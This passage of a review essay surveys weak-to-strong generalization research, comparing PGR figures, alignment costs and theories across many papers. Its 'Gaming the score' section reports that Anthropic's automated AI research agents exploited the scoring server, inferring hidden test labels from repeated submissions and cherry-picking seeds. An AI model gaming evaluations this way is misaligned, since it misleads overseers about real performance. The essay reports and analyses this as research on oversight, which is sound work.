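The experiment measures the effect of weak preference labels on a finished assistant, which Burns and colleagues left out. The students' win rates were 5.5 to 15.1 points below those of their ceilings. Whether people would notice the same difference depends on how well GPT-4o's judgements match theirs. The experiment also provides little evidence about heavy optimization against a reward model, because DPO learns from a fixed set of comparisons and doesn't search for answers that the supervisor overrates. For reward models, the 2026 study *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* traced most of the loss to a change in the type of conversation, which would have hurt students trained on correct labels too.

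*A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning* (Ye, Xiao and Hui, 2024) uses tasks closer to the ones alignment researchers care about. In the safety task, GPT-2 medium learned to tell unsafe requests from safe ones using labels from GPT-2 small. The supervisor scored 72.5%, the student 75.0% and the ceiling 86.3%, for a PGR of 18%. When several supervisors were trained and voted on the labels, the student improved to 75.4%, but PGR fell to 17% because the supervisor's score rose by more than the student's.

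Both models date from 2019 and are very small by current standards. The data may also make the task easier than it looks. The unsafe requests came from collections designed to test safety, and the team asked ChatGPT to write safe ones. A classifier could learn to recognize ChatGPT's style or usual topics without learning much about safety.

The toxicity experiment used GPT-1 as the supervisor and GPT-2 as the student. Ye and colleagues scored the toxicity of each model's text continuations from 0 to 1, where lower is better. The averages were 0.259 for the supervisor, 0.222 for the student and 0.200 for the ceiling. They give a PGR of 0.373, but their formula gives 0.037 / 0.059, or 0.63. The printed figure equals the share of the gap that was not recovered, 0.022 / 0.059, which they seem to have reported by mistake.

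Even the corrected 63% needs careful interpretation, because the score doesn't measure whether the text makes sense. One of the student's continuations reads "i am a black knight in the face of the world". Such text can be harmless but useless, so a loss of ability can look like a gain in alignment. An experiment on alignment cost would have to measure both ability and alignment.

In the legal reasoning task, GPT-2 medium learned from GPT-2 small to judge whether a passage of a privacy policy helps answer a user's question. The student did better than its supervisor, but Ye and colleagues show the results only in a chart. The safety and legal tasks are both yes-or-no classification, although the study is presented as a step beyond it. The models generate text only in the toxicity task.

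### Fairness, robustness and privacy

Pawelczyk, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Trust*, asked whether a student picks up other desirable properties from its supervisor. They used Pythia models, an open family, with 14 million parameters for the supervisor and 410 million for the student. They tested four properties:

- **Fairness:** how similar the model's predictions of high income are for men and women in US census data.
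- **Robustness to style:** how well it judges the sentiment of reworded sentences, some in Shakespearean English.
- **Robustness to attack:** how well it handles text that someone has altered to fool it.
- **Privacy:** how rarely it reproduces personal details from the emails it was trained on.

The team ran everything in three versions. They trained both models for the task alone, then added a training term for the property to the supervisor only, then to both models. They counted a result as a success when the student did better on the property than its supervisor and the ceiling did better than the student.

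| Extra training for the property | Fairness | Robustness to style | Robustness to attack | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither model | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Supervisor only | No | Yes | No | No |
| Both models | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The middle row best tests whether a well-behaved supervisor can pass on its behaviour through labels alone, and only robustness to style was passed on. The supervisor reached 72% on this property and the student 75%. The extra training raised the supervisor's robustness to attack from 71% to 78%, but the student couldn't match it. In the last row, the developer trains the student for the property directly. For fairness, this requires knowing the sex of each person in the data, so its success doesn't come from weak supervision alone.

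The privacy experiment failed for a different reason. Extra training lowered the share of private text that attackers could extract from the supervisor from 18% to 14%. The student's share barely changed, from 45% to 44%, because larger models memorize more and the student was trained on a separate set of emails without any protection. Training the student for privacy as well lowered its share to 26%, still well above the supervisor's. Greater capability can make a model worse than its supervisor on some properties. Here even the ceiling was less private than the supervisor, so the gap is reversed and PGR has no useful meaning.

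This study also comes closer than most to measuring an alignment tax. For fairness and robustness to attack, the team compared the accuracy of models with and without the extra training, either of which a developer could choose. The extra training reduced accuracy by at most 1.5% and improved the properties by up to 3 points, which for fairness meant a 60% smaller difference between men and women. The models are very small and the tasks simple, so these figures may not carry over to current assistants.

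### Written solutions to maths problems

In most of these experiments, the weak label is a single answer or a probability. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (Yang, Ma and Liu, 2024) used whole written solutions instead. Three smaller models, Llama2-7b, Gemma-2b and Mistral-7b, each supervised Llama2-70b on GSM8K, which contains grade-school maths problems, and MATH, which contains harder competition problems. A student that learns from complete solutions can copy faulty reasoning as well as wrong answers. In one of the paper's examples, Bob has 10 roommates and John has five more than twice as many. The supervisor left out the doubling and answered 15 instead of 25.

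Plain fine-tuning on all of these solutions did poorly. Yang and colleagues then trained the strong model on only some of the problems. They showed it four of the supervisor's solutions as examples, had it solve the training problems itself, and kept the problems where both models reached the same final answer, since two models are less likely to agree on a wrong number than on the right one. With Gemma-2b as the supervisor, the strong model scored 27 points higher on GSM8K after this training than after plain fine-tuning. Training it to prefer its own confident solutions over the supervisor's conflicting ones added another 8.5 points.

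None of this used correct answers, so plain fine-tuning had left at least 35 points of the strong model's ability unused. A PGR calculated at that stage would have badly understated how much the weak supervisor could help recover. On the hardest MATH problems, the final student beat the ceiling model trained on correct solutions, which would put PGR above 1. Learning to prefer good solutions over bad ones may have taught the student something that the ceiling model did not learn from copying correct solutions.

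Yang and colleagues also had Llama3-8b-instruct supervise Llama3-70b on OlympicArena, a set of olympiad problems. They had no correct answers to train on, so they couldn't train a ceiling model and compared students only with each other. Their method beat plain fine-tuning by 3.2 points. Developers of a superhuman system would have no ceiling either, so they could make only this kind of comparison.

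### Which figures can be compared

The table lists the main results, with a reason for caution about each in the last column. An asterisk marks a PGR calculated from the published scores. Only the two rows for clean photographs can be compared directly with the first paper, which reported PGRs of 58% for the ResNet-50 and 42% for the ViT-B/8.

| Study | Supervisor and student | Task and score | PGR | Why it is hard to compare |
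|---|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI | Qwen1.5 0.5B, Llama 3 8B | 21 language datasets, ROC AUC | Above 0 on all 21 | No average; students already used the confidence loss |
| Jeon and colleagues | AlexNet, DINO ResNet-50 | Clean photographs, accuracy | 74% | Small gap, so PGR is sensitive to training details |
| Jeon and colleagues | AlexNet, DINO ViT-B/8 | Clean photographs, accuracy | 61%* | Retrained supervisor |
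| Jeon and colleagues | AlexNet, DINO ViT-B/8 | Photographs from new places, hospitals and years, accuracy | 2% on average | Supervisor labels unfamiliar material |
| Jeon and colleagues | Qwen2.5-0.5B, Qwen2.5-7B | Harmlessness preferences, GPT-4o win rate | 23% | Scores finished answers, not a reward model; large sampling error |
| Guo and colleagues | ResNet-50, ViT-B | ImageNet, accuracy | 62%* | Supervisor probably labelled its own training pictures |
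| Ye and colleagues | GPT-2 small, GPT-2 medium | Unsafe requests, accuracy | 18% | Very small models; safe and unsafe requests from different sources |
| Ye and colleagues | GPT-1, GPT-2 | Toxicity of written text | 63%* (printed as 37%) | Score ignores whether the text makes sense |
| Liu and colleagues | Ten pairs of image networks | Four datasets with misleading backgrounds or other cues, gain in accuracy | None | Gain over the supervisor, with no ceiling |
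| Pawelczyk and colleagues | Pythia 14M, Pythia 410M | Fairness, robustness, privacy | None | Judges success by the order of the three models' scores, not by the share of the gap recovered |
| Yang and colleagues | Gemma-2b, Llama2-70b | GSM8K, accuracy | None | Gain over plain fine-tuning, not over the supervisor |

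## The research effort needed to recover more

A PGR depends on the training method as well as on the two models and the task. Yang's team raised a strong model's score on GSM8K by about 35 points by changing only how the model learned from the supervisor's solutions. A low PGR can therefore mean that weak labels cannot bring out what the strong model knows, or that nobody has yet found out how to use them. Finding out takes researchers' time and computing power, so it is part of the development tax. Anthropic's work with AI agents gives some idea of how much time and computing power this takes and how far the results carry over.

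### Anthropic's automated researchers

In the project's technical report, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat as the supervisor and Qwen3-4B-Base as the student. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Some test items came from the same collections as the training data, and the rest came from two others.

For comparison, two of the authors spent seven days tuning four existing methods: plain fine-tuning, training only on labels the supervisor was confident about, relying on the strong model's own predictions, and training the strong model to write critiques that help the supervisor judge. The best method reached a PGR of 0.23.

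The nine agents shared their findings with one another and sent predictions to the scoring server, which held the correct test labels. They recovered 0.97 of the performance gap in five days, for about $18,000.

The human effort may have cost about as much. If a researcher costs $150 an hour and works eight hours a day, two researchers cost $16,800 over seven days. But the humans tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and test them around the clock, so the comparison is weak evidence of who is better at research.

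The organisation of the search also mattered. In the run that reached 0.97, each agent started from a different, deliberately vague suggestion. Anthropic reports that without those suggestions, agents using the same models on the same task soon settled on similar ideas and reached a little under three times the human result.

Some of the agents' methods were simple. One trained the student for two passes on the half of the examples the supervisor was most confident about, then for three passes on all of them at half the learning rate. This method reached 0.68, although it closely resembles one the humans had tuned. The humans' 0.23 was therefore probably due as much to the limits of a week's work as to the difficulty of the task.

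A more elaborate method reached 0.78 by estimating when the supervisor was likely to be wrong. It prompted the untrained strong model for its preference in several ways, compared the answers with the weak labels, and replaced each label with a probability based on both. It then trained a student on these probabilities and used the student's predictions to improve them, doing this twice.

Another method reached a PGR of 0.93 partly by training 16 students and combining their predictions. Each student also judged every pair of answers in both orders, so one judgment took 32 predictions instead of one. Under Leike's conversion of lost performance into extra computation, that is an alignment tax of 3,100%, which PGR does not measure. A developer might accept this for a reward model, which runs mostly during training, but would be unlikely to accept it for a product that answers customers. The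 developer could drop the extra students if a single model could learn to imitate their combined judgments, though that would take another round of training.

### Gaming the score

The agents ran code to read off the answers and chose the most common solution to a maths problem. They also found ways to exploit the scoring server. One was to train the same method from many random starting points, keep the student with the best test score and use it to train the next student. Another was to work out the correct test labels from the scores.

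The second trick uses the PGR formula to work out test answers. Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no items and the gap between supervisor and ceiling is 10 points. Changing one prediction moves accuracy by 0.1 points and PGR by 0.01, up if the new answer is right and down if it is wrong. An agent can therefore learn the answer to any item by changing its prediction and checking the score. Anthropic's agents did this for the five items they were least sure about. With 1,001 submissions, an agent could learn every answer.

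Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, around ten over hundreds of hours of work. With looser limits, the agents rationed their submissions and still used the same tricks. Wen, Qiu and colleagues had not predicted any of these hacks, and new ones appeared after they patched the environment.

Honest entries also benefited from repeated scoring, because the highest score among many attempts partly reflects luck. The team acknowledges that unlimited scoring turned its test set into a validation set, which is data used to choose between methods. The 0.97 is therefore likely somewhat too high even if nobody cheated.

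### Results on other data

The team ran a fairer test by applying two of the agents' methods to maths and coding tasks that had played no part in choosing the methods. In these tasks, the student had to judge whether a solution was correct. The team allowed changes to settings such as the learning rate, but not to the methods themselves. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding. The other reached 0.75 on maths but hurt performance on coding, because it relied on the strong model's untrained predictions, which were much worse for code.

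Most of the hand-tuned baselines had scored around 0.2, so after a week of human work the tasks looked about equally hard. A better method then recovered nearly all of the performance gap in maths but only half of it in coding. This is some evidence that coding is harder for weak supervision, though an agent that searched directly on coding problems might have found a better method for them.

These results also need some caution because, on maths and coding, the agents had found patterns in the data that revealed the answers without any help from the supervisor. Methods that used these patterns also did well on harder or newer test questions in the same subjects, which were supposed to expose such methods. The team therefore recommends searching on several datasets at once and testing the resulting methods on entirely new ones.

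The trial on Claude Sonnet 4 showed a gain of only 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic's announcement says the trial used the agents' most effective method, but the technical report identifies it as the label-correcting method, which had a PGR of 0.78. When the production model had to choose between two answers, its preferences were too weak to correct the supervisor's labels. The team suspects that it asked the question badly, since it did not let the model reason before choosing.

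Searching directly on a larger model would cost more per trial. The team chose small models partly to keep each fine-tuning run under two hours. If half of the $18,000 was spent on training, and each run on a larger model cost 100 times as much, the same search would cost $909,000. A large developer could afford that for one model, but might not want to repeat it for every task and every new generation of models.

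Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, extended the approach from PGR to ten measurable failures, such as deception and giving in to users' false beliefs. They found methods that also worked on benchmarks the agents had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

### Using weak labels only where they are needed

Human researchers have also improved on plain fine-tuning. Lang and colleagues observed that weak labels can do harm when the strong model already knows the answer, so they train it to estimate the probability that it knows the answer to a question. To do this, they ask it questions from another dataset, such as the science questions in ARC, and use ground-truth labels to mark each answer right or wrong.

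On the task itself, the student learns from its own answer if that probability is above 80%, and otherwise from the weak label. For the "acid snow" item, for example, the model's estimate was 13.4%, so it would learn from the weak label. The team also adjusts each weak label, so that the final label is 90% the original and 10% a weighted average of the labels of similar questions.

The table compares the PGR of a Qwen-14B student under this method, plain fine-tuning and the auxiliary confidence loss. BoolQ is a set of yes-or-no reading questions.

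| Supervisor | Task | Plain fine-tuning | Confidence loss | Selective training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | SciQ | 46% | 61% | 65% |
| GPT-2 | BoolQ | 4% | −11% | 15% |
| GPT-2 | CosmosQA | 21% | 27% | 35% |
| Qwen-1.8B | SciQ | 45% | 59% | 71% |
| Qwen-1.8B | BoolQ | 18% | 33% | 41% |
| Qwen-1.8B | CosmosQA | 21% | 21% | 45% |

Selective training did best in every row, but its margin varied. On BoolQ with the Qwen-1.8B supervisor, changing the loss function alone recovered 40% of the performance gap. With GPT-2 as the supervisor, the selectively trained student still finished 21 points below its ceiling on BoolQ.

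The extra requirements are a second training objective and ground-truth labels from a different task. A developer could collect such labels for questions people can answer, but the estimate of what the model knows must then stay accurate on questions they can't. Lang and colleagues tested this by training the estimator only on ARC and measuring how well it separated questions the model could answer from those it could not. On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, it scored 89 on SciQ and 80 on CosmosQA, but 48 on the maths problems in GSM8K. Even an estimator trained on GSM8K itself scored only 69. In maths, a student using the ARC estimator would choose more or less at random when to rely on its own answers.

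### Learning from what alignment changed

*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) improves the supervisor's written answers. The method needs two versions of the weak model, one from before it was aligned and one from after. As the weak model writes an answer, it chooses each token by a score:

score = (1 − α) × log(probability after / probability before) + α × log(probability after)

The first term favours tokens that alignment made more likely, and α sets the balance. Suppose α is 0.5, and alignment left one token's probability at 0.4 but raised another's from 0.1 to 0.3. Ordinary decoding would usually favour the first token, but the scores are −0.46 and −0.05, so this method picks the second. A cut-off removes tokens with very low probability under the aligned model, since a rise from a near-zero probability to a very small one would otherwise count heavily.

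The strong student first trains on the answers written this way. It then generates answers itself and learns, through direct preference optimization, to prefer the supervisor's contrastive answers over its own.

The experiments had no ceiling, so PGR cannot be calculated. Each model's score is instead the average of four win rates, which measure how often GPT-4 preferred its answers to those of a reference model. With Qwen2.5 models of 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, the aligned supervisor scored 37.8 and the strong model scored 35.2 before any further training. After plain fine-tuning on the aligned supervisor's answers, the student scored 35.9. With the contrastive method, it scored 52.7. If the ceiling was higher than the supervisor's score, PGR went from slightly negative to clearly positive.

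The method also worked across model families. With a Llama supervisor, the same Qwen student scored 51.7, one point lower. Training took about a quarter more GPU time than plain fine-tuning, not counting the time to generate the answers beforehand. Someone must also choose α, which the researchers did by trying several values for each weak model.

The experiments used no human feedback to train the student, but it benefited from earlier feedback in two ways. The student was an instruction-tuned model that had already gone through its developer's alignment training, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model had ranked the answers used to align the 3-billion-parameter supervisor. In the situation the experiments are meant to imitate, nobody would have a reward model more capable than the human supervisor unless they had already solved much of the problem.

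### Filtering in two stages

In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had the supervisor answer each maths problem ten times and measured its confidence as the share of attempts that matched its most common answer. They then trained the strong model only on problems above a confidence threshold.

Filtering makes the labels more accurate but removes hard problems. On the MATH dataset, which rates problems from 1 (easiest) to 5 (hardest), a stricter threshold lowered the average difficulty from 3.48 to 2.66. The share of problems on counting and probability fell from 10.8% to 4.3%. So in the second stage, the newly trained strong model answers the discarded problems. The team adds its confident answers to the training set and trains a fresh copy of the strong model on the combined set.

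Each PGR in the table is the best the team found over all the thresholds it tried. The gap is the difference in accuracy between the supervisor and the ceiling, in percentage points.

| Supervisor and student | Task | Gap | Plain fine-tuning | First stage | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B | GSM8K | 5.6 | 7% | 99% | 121% |
| Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B | MATH | 9.4 | 36% | 113% | 121% |
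| DeepSeek 7B, DeepSeek 67B | GSM8K | 27.3 | 51% | 83% | 90% |
| DeepSeek 7B, DeepSeek 67B | MATH | 8.2 | 66% | 120% | 127% |

Neither stage needs a correct answer to any training problem, but choosing the threshold does. For MATH, the best first-stage threshold was 70% for the Llama pair and 30% for the DeepSeek pair. Using 70% for DeepSeek would have given a PGR of 61%, a little worse than plain fine-tuning, and using 30% for Llama would have given 36%, the same as plain fine-tuning. The most extreme threshold gave the Llama pair a PGR of −13%. A developer without ground-truth labels could not have told these settings apart. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the best threshold varies widely between tasks and leave choosing it automatically to future work.

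The search for thresholds also takes most of the extra effort. For the Llama pair on GSM8K, the team trained 24 filtered students, where plain fine-tuning needs one. The supervisor had to write ten answers to each of 7,000 problems, and the strong model had to answer the discarded problems. All the fine-tuning ran on 64 Nvidia H100 GPUs.

The team's MATH test had only 500 problems. At an accuracy of about 20%, the sampling error is 1.8 points, which equals 22 points of PGR when the performance gap is 8.2 points. To check its results, the team tested 13 of the DeepSeek students on 5,000 problems. PGR fell for 12 of them. The best setting's PGR dropped from 127% to 107%, and the number of students above their ceiling fell from seven to three.

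Shi and colleagues conclude that the smaller test was reliable and attribute the lower PGRs to the supervisor, which scored 9.3% on the larger test and 11.4% on the smaller one. But most of the drop came from the student doing worse and the ceiling model doing better. If only the supervisor's score had changed, the best setting's PGR would have fallen to 121%, and the PGR of any student below its ceiling would have risen. Some of the drop is expected after choosing the best of many settings on a small test. The method still looks far better than plain fine-tuning, but whether it beats the ceiling is much less certain.

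### Debate before labelling

A supervisor might also produce better labels if stronger models helped it judge. Lang, Huang and Li argued for this in *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025). An earlier paper, *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (2024), describes one procedure. For each SciQ item, one auxiliary model argues that the answer is correct and another that it is wrong. They respond to each other for several rounds, then the weak supervisor reads both final arguments and labels the item. The strong student trains on these labels.

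Every label then requires several pieces of text from the auxiliary models, so the extra computation grows with the number of rounds. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which studies reinforcement learning with feedback from an AI judge, suggests that extra rounds help more when the judge is weak. When the researchers stopped the judge from reasoning step by step and limited its response to fewer than fifty words, its verdicts were more reliable if an opponent replied to the first model, and more reliable still if the first model could answer back. In preliminary tests with the normal judge, three turns were no better than two. This is encouraging for supervising far more capable models, but the researchers call it tentative, and they handicapped a capable judge instead of using a less capable one.

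### Does a PGR near 1 mean almost no tax?

The best evidence that one search can serve many tasks is Anthropic's maths result. A method that agents found on chat data recovered 94% of the performance gap on maths without any change to its design. When a method transfers like this, a developer pays for the search once and can reuse the result, so the cost per task could be tiny even if the search was expensive. Anthropic also published its code, so other developers need not pay for the search.

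Suppose a developer has ground-truth labels for chat but not for code. The method with the best chat score transfers poorly and recovers 47% of the performance gap on code, but without code labels the developer can't tell whether it recovered 47% or 94%. The second method would have made performance on code worse, and the developer couldn't have detected that either. Even 47% may be more than a developer without labels would get, since the team allowed new settings for each task. The PGR that matters here is the one on the task without labels, and the 97% on chat is weak evidence of it.

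The ceiling may also be too low because less research went into it. Shi's final Llama student scored 35.2% on MATH, against 33.2% for the ceiling model and 23.8% for the supervisor. Nobody spent 23 training runs looking for better ways to use the ground-truth labels. If similar effort had raised the ceiling to 38%, PGR would have been 80% instead of 121%. A rival with good labels could make that effort, so a developer whose student matches a ceiling from plain fine-tuning may still have a weaker model than the rival.

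Where the labels don't exist, the developer has to buy them or do without a search. Suppose two methods differ by 10 points of PGR and the performance gap is 10 points of accuracy, so their students differ by one point of accuracy. If the students disagree on a tenth of the items, reducing the sampling error of the difference to half a point takes about 4,000 labelled items. If each label takes an expert one hour at $150 an hour, the labels cost $600,000, more than thirty times what Anthropic spent on its search. A search that tries hundreds of methods on the same items would need more labels, because it would start to overfit to them. The estimate also assumes that an expert can find the right answer in an hour.

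Anthropic hopes to avoid some of this effort by using the agents' methods to train the agents. If a method worked across many subjects, developers could use it with weak supervision to train agents to evaluate aspects of research that are hard to score, such as how well a project is planned. The agents' judgements could then replace some of the missing labels. But the method would have to work in a new subject where nobody can measure PGR, and so far the agents' best method has worked well in only one of the two new subjects where it was tested.

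## What determines how much performance is lost

When developers can't measure performance gap recovered (PGR), they have to predict it. Predicting it for models far beyond today's requires a theory of what a student learns from flawed labels. Several groups have worked on such a theory since 2024. They agree that a student beats its supervisor by copying only some of the supervisor's mistakes, but they describe the copied mistakes differently.

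### Copied mistakes and random ones

Burns and colleagues measured how often students agreed with their supervisors on the language tasks. Agreement was often higher than the supervisor's accuracy, so the students must have repeated some wrong answers. But larger students agreed with their supervisors less than smaller ones did, especially on items the supervisor got wrong. This surprised the team, because a larger model has more capacity to imitate.

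Suppose, for example, that a supervisor gets 70% of yes-or-no items right, and a student repeats 90% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. The student is right whenever it rejects a wrong answer, so its accuracy is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 75%. A larger student that repeats the same share of right answers but only 45% of the wrong ones scores 79.5%. If the ceiling is 90% for both, PGR nearly doubles, from 25% to about 48%.

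The performance lost depends on the kind of errors in the weak labels as well as their number. In a synthetic experiment, Burns and colleagues trained a linear probe on GPT-4's activations with artificial weak labels. When the labels came from a classifier that used a subset of those same activations, the probe was able to reproduce the classifier's mistakes and was no more accurate than the labels. When the errors came from flipping correct labels at random, they had no pattern for the probe to learn, and it came close to the best accuracy it could reach. Mixtures of the two kinds of error gave results in between.

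Two supervisors with the same accuracy can produce very different PGRs, one near 0 and the other near 100%, so knowing that human reviewers are right 70% of the time would not be enough to predict how much of the performance gap a superhuman student would recover.

### The misfit inequality

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, turned the idea that a student gains by disagreeing with its supervisor into a theorem. They consider tasks where the answer is a number and the error is the average squared distance from the true value. The *misfit* is the average squared distance between the student's answers and the supervisor's. Under their assumptions,

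student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

Suppose a supervisor guesses a ten-year-old's age from two photographs taken on the same day, and answers 13 and 9. Its squared errors are 9 and 1, which average 5. The student recognises that both pictures show the same child, so it gives one answer for both, 11, which is the closest to the two labels. Its squared error is 1, and its misfit, the average squared difference between its answers and the supervisor's, is 4. The student's error is therefore lower than the supervisor's by exactly the misfit. If the supervisor had answered 13 both times, the student would have learned 13, so the misfit would be 0 and the student would be no more accurate than the supervisor.

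The theorem has three main assumptions. The student must be able to express the true answers. It must find the best possible fit to the weak labels over all inputs, not only those in its training set. And the set of functions it can learn must be convex, meaning that if it can learn two functions, it can also learn any weighted average of them. Training only the last layer of a network meets this last condition, but fine-tuning the whole network generally doesn't.

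The proof is geometric. Training moves from the supervisor's answers to the nearest point in the student's set. Because that set is convex, this point is closer than the supervisor's answers to everything else in the set, including the truth.

Under these assumptions a ceiling model would make no errors, so dividing by the supervisor's error turns the inequality into a prediction about PGR:

PGR ≥ misfit / supervisor's error

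In the photograph example this gives 4/5, or 80%, which is also the true PGR. When the student trains only a last linear layer, the two sides are always equal.

The assumptions rarely hold exactly, so Charikar and colleagues also proved a version for students that can only approximate the truth and that see a limited number of weak labels. This version adds error terms to the right-hand side. The terms for limited data shrink with the fourth root of the number of labels, so halving them takes 16 times as many labels.

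The team tested the theory on artificial data, physical properties of molecules, scores for school essays and French reviews of public services. In plots of gain against misfit, the points lie close to the line where the two are equal. In most of these tests, however, the student trained only a last linear layer, where gain and misfit are mathematically equal except for the error terms, so the close match is less impressive than it looks.

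Those error terms were not small. In all 24 combinations of three molecular datasets and eight supervisors, the student's error was higher than the supervisor's error minus the misfit. In one case, the inequality without error terms gives an upper limit of −0.89 on the student's error, although a squared error cannot be negative. The actual error was 1.39. Choosing the supervisor with the lowest predicted limit still produced the best student on two of the three datasets, but calculating that limit requires the supervisor's true error, and therefore ground-truth labels.

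The same team found that disagreement can also be a bad sign. When they swapped the models so that the better one supervised the worse one, the misfit matched the student's loss instead of its gain. The same thing happened without a swap when they sharply cut the pretraining data, because the larger network then learned worse features than the smaller one and became the weaker model. A developer who sees a new model disagree with human reviewers therefore needs some other reason to believe the model is right.

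### Mistakes that the student's features can express

The misfit inequality doesn't explain why some pairs of models have a large misfit and others a small one. Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trace the difference to the two models' main features. These are the directions in a model's internal activations that vary in the same reliable way across the training data and new data. A supervisor makes mistakes where its main features can't express the right answer. The student inherits the part of those mistakes that its own main features can express. As a formula,

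gap between student and ceiling ≈ ‖P_s (I − P_w) y‖² / n

Here y is the list of correct answers for n examples. Multiplying y by P_w keeps the part that the supervisor's main features can express, so (I − P_w) y is the part the supervisor misses. Multiplying that by P_s keeps the part the student can express. The gap is the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the ceiling's.

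A toy example in the paper separates the mistakes that the student copies from the ones it doesn't. The true answers vary around 0 with a variance of 1. The student has a feature that equals the true answer, and the supervisor has a noisy version of it. To minimize its error, the supervisor shrinks its predictions toward 0, predicting 0.6 times the true answer plus random noise. Its error is 0.4, of which 0.16 comes from the shrinking and 0.24 from the noise. The student learns to average out the noise but still predicts 0.6 times the true answer, so its error on new data is 0.16. Its misfit is 0.24, which equals its improvement over the supervisor.

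PGR in this example is 60%, assuming the ceiling has almost no error. More generally, if the supervisor's error is e, the student's is e², so the unrecovered share of the gap is also e. That share would be 10% for a supervisor with an error of 0.1 and 80% for one with an error of 0.8.

In the same example, the student fits its training labels almost perfectly, including the noise. It memorises the noise using features that don't carry over to new examples, so this does no harm at test time. Close agreement with the supervisor on the training data therefore doesn't prove that the student will repeat the supervisor's mistakes elsewhere.

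Xue and colleagues derived a measure of the overlap between what the supervisor misses and what the student can express. Calculating it requires both models' activations but no labels. They tested it on 150 small transformers that supervised a model of molecules, 22 text-embedding models that supervised a stronger one on moral judgements, and 28 language models that supervised Qwen-7B on science questions, product reviews and reading comprehension. In all three cases, the measure correlated strongly with the student's error. Among the smaller language models, it predicted the student's error on reading comprehension much better than the supervisor's size did.

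This is the broadest test of the three theories, and it includes classification and fine-tuning of whole models, which the mathematics does not cover. But the measure predicts the order of the students' errors, not their size. With one student the ceiling stays the same, so ranking the errors also ranks the shortfalls, but not necessarily the PGRs, which also depend on the supervisors' scores. A developer could use the measure to choose between supervisors but not to estimate what share of performance would be lost.

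### Overlap between the two models' features

Of the three theories, only the one by Dong and colleagues gives a formula for PGR. They assume that both models are capable of the task and that the supervisor's mistakes come mostly from noise in the small set of labels it learned from. Those mistakes live in the supervisor's features, so the student copies them only where its own features overlap. With negligible errors from other sources, the formula is

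unrecovered share ≤ [overlap + (student's features / weak labels) × (supervisor's features − overlap)] / supervisor's features

"Features" here means the number of dimensions a model needs to represent the task. More weak labels reduce the second term but not the first, so they cannot remove mistakes in the shared features. The paper gives the example of one model that recognises a car's brand from its logo and another that uses the car's overall design. If the design model is the supervisor, its mistakes about shapes have almost no connection to logos, so they act like random noise that the logo model can average away.

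The team's age-estimation experiment tested this with five image networks as supervisors for one student, CLIP-B32. PGR tended to be higher when the overlap was a smaller share of the supervisor's features. Adding random noise to the training labels also raised PGR, because it gave the supervisor more mistakes of the kind a student can remove. This increase came from a worse supervisor, so it doesn't mean the student was better.

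In simulations with very little label noise, the student sometimes failed to beat its supervisor. This seriously limits forecasting, because the main worry about human reviewers is systematic error rather than chance mistakes, and Dong and colleagues leave open how much systematic error a student can correct.

### What pretraining contributes

These three theories take the student's features as given. Two 2026 papers study how the student acquires useful features and how training elicits them.

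*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models the task as finding one correct direction in a high-dimensional space. A student that starts from a random direction is almost at right angles to the correct one, and for tasks that are hard in a specific mathematical sense, it stays there. In that setting, even a model trained on ground-truth labels does worse than the weak supervisor, so PGR would have no useful meaning. Pretraining starts the student close enough to the correct direction for the weak labels to move it closer.

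The theorem guarantees a pull toward the correct direction of at least μr² − φr, where r is the student's distance from that direction, φ bounds the supervisor's bias, and μ measures how strongly correct labels would attract the student. The guarantee ends where r equals φ/μ, and more training on the same labels doesn't lower that limit. For example, if φ were 0.1 and μ were 0.5, the student would be sure to get within a distance of about 0.2, and halving the supervisor's bias would reduce that to about 0.1.

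To see whether this happens in real models, Yao and colleagues used hundreds of versions of the open models Pythia and OLMo, saved at different points in pretraining. Early versions failed to beat their supervisors, and the ability appeared in a transition during pretraining. Students also did better when the model encoded concepts as directions in its activations. Yao and colleagues make their claim about language models, and they acknowledge theoretical work in which students beat their supervisors without pretraining.

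Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study two-layer reward models. Pretraining gives the student the approximate direction of the relevant feature, and it must learn the exact direction from a supervisor that specialises in the task. They prove that it does so efficiently, but their guarantee holds only up to an accuracy set by the largest of three quantities: the supervisor's prediction error, the supervisor's error in the direction of the feature, and the share of training inputs unrelated to the task.

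In this setting, the student surpasses the supervisor by learning the supervisor's specialty while keeping other abilities that the supervisor never had. The guarantee doesn't show that the student outperforms the supervisor on that specialty, so it doesn't prove that PGR is positive.

The result about other abilities is still relevant to alignment cost, because PGR on one task doesn't measure damage to them. In simulations, weak supervision left the features for a second task almost unchanged, while ordinary fine-tuning on correct labels overwrote many of them. But the weakly supervised student trained mostly on inputs related to its task, while the other model trained on random ones. A developer with correct labels could also choose relevant inputs, and Awano and Suzuki expect that other fine-tuning methods could avoid the forgetting. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that flawed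 labels are safer for a model's other abilities than correct ones.

### When the student pulls further ahead

None of these five papers derives how the unrecovered share changes as the capability gap widens. Their formulas determine this only under a further assumption about how the student's features change, and different plausible assumptions imply opposite trends.

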